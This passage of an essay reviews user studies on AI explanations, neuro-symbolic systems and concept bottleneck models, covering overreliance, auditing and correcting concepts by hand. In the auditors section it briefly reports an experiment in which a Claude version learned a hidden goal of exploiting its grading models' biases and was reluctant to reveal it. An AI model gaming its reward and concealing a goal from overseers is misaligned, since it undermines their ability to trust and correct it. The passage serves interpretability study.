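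Knowing the subject gives people some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions led both groups to make wrong decisions, whether the AI gave a bare label, reasons in words or highlighted text. The tutors were misled less often overall, but not when the suggestion came with reasons alone.

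One explanation is that people treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and don't examine the reasons themselves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence for this, including a study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations about brain scans. It recommends making users do something, such as state why an answer might be wrong, before they can accept it. That advice is consistent with the apartment experiment, where results improved when people made their own estimates first.

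These problems help to explain why teams of a person and an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Scaraggi and colleagues cite this finding from Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 370 experiments. Teams were more likely to do worse when the task was to make a decision, and when the AI was better at it than the person.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes one study that reached this conclusion and another in which explanations raised people's trust in right and wrong answers alike. In the second study, clickable sources worked better because they encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. This favours rule traces, which break a decision into separate claims, but people can't always check those claims themselves. A passenger can check "red light"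 by looking through the windscreen, but a patient needs a laboratory report to check "creatinine above the limit".

### User studies of systems with named concepts

Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI have seldom tested whether its explanations have this advantage. Michel-Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers in the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of leading conferences and found 54 that used neuro-symbolic methods mainly to make AI more trustworthy. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness, one was about safety, and none were about privacy. The review left out papers that were mainly about robustness.

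They cite only five papers that included user studies. The systems in those papers included ones that diagnose patients through dialogue, detect fake news from how it spreads, and explain an agent's decisions in concepts the user had chosen. The studies followed no common standard, which makes the methods hard to compare. Most of the 54 papers also included no check of how well their explanations matched the actual decision process, and readers usually had to understand a method in depth to judge that. The later review of 273 studies, described above, also found few tests on people.

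The nearest substitute is research on concept bottleneck models, which use learned weights where a neuro-symbolic system has fixed rules. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested these models with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In their first study, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and the researchers chose the emails so that it classified eight of the ten correctly.

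| What people saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| The email only | 76% |
| The email and the model's answer | 81% |
| The same, plus the concepts | 83% |
| The same, plus the ability to change the concepts | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts, but couldn't change them, were right 68% of the time. This difference was barely significant, but it is the opposite of what happened with the apartments, perhaps because comparing six words with an email is easier than comparing a formula with a floor plan.

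In the second study, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart using features such as a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that showing people concepts can make them more accurate than showing them only an answer, especially if they can change the concepts. But this happened only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people made changes. People chose whether to make changes, so some of the benefit may be due to how careful the people who made them were. Incorrect concepts may also have reduced people's trust in the model, which is the right reaction if the concepts are often wrong.

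Earlier experiments were less encouraging. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In one, 12 clinicians with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images with a model that got about 70% of them right. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. The models showed concepts such as "scale" for skin or the total value of a hand of cards, and many participants could adjust them with sliders.

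With these features, people's decisions agreed more with the model's but were not significantly more accurate, and some people trusted the model when they shouldn't have. Many never used the sliders; seven of the clinicians did, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had them. Understanding the model took several rounds of making changes and watching the results, which a busy clinician may not have time for.

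### What auditors and engineers can use

Defenders of readable systems can reply that all these studies tested the wrong people. An engineer or a regulator can spend weeks reading a system's rules to find faults before it makes thousands of decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that the best approach for a regulator may differ from the best one for a data scientist or a manager. The apartment experiments provide little evidence about people whose job is to check whether $350,000 per bathroom makes sense.

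The work of the consultants in Colorado and the crash investigators in Tempe supports this reply. But these are individual cases, not controlled comparisons, and the people involved already knew or suspected that something was wrong. Expertise alone may not be enough. Michel-Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations helped novices work with AI but did not necessarily help experts, although those experts were using the system to make decisions rather than auditing it.

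New tools also let auditors examine the internal features of neural models. Anthropic describes an experiment with a version of Claude that had learned a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that graded it during training. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found the goal represented in its features. A rule trace could not have exposed such a goal if nobody had defined a symbol for it. However, the researchers had to interpret the features, whereas an auditor can compare a written rule directly with a law.

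### Correcting concepts by hand

Named concepts also let people correct individual decisions. If a model misses the stripes on a sparrow's chest, a birdwatcher can switch "striped chest" on and see whether the answer changes. Marra and colleagues add that engineers could use such corrections to train the model not to repeat the mistake.

Tests on stored images show that corrections can improve the output considerably. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that classifies an image only from a written caption. The researchers took images from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on a set of flower photographs rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, and the gains on other datasets were similar. But the researchers chose the concepts using the correct answer, which someone who needed the system would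 not know.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) investigated why corrections work. The researchers strengthened the concepts present in each image, then repeated the test after shuffling which concept name went with which part of the model. The benefit depended on the names matching what the model had learned. In one example, the model had labelled an image "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that wasn't there, and deleting that concept corrected the label.

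This dependence on names is dangerous in a system with a reasoning shortcut. Suppose an engineer replays the recording of the car that stopped for a pedestrian. She sees "red light: 0.97", knows that the road had no traffic lights, and sets the value to zero. Her correction is accurate, but the rule layer now has no strong input for stopping, so the simulated car drives at the pedestrian. To make the car stop for the right reason, she also has to set "pedestrian" to one.

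If she stops after the first change, though, the simulation will at least show her that something is wrong. The car drove on with a person in full view, so the network must have missed the pedestrian, and the false red light had hidden this error by making the car stop. A record of correct stops would not have revealed the mistake, and an ordinary neural network would have had no "red light" value for her to change.
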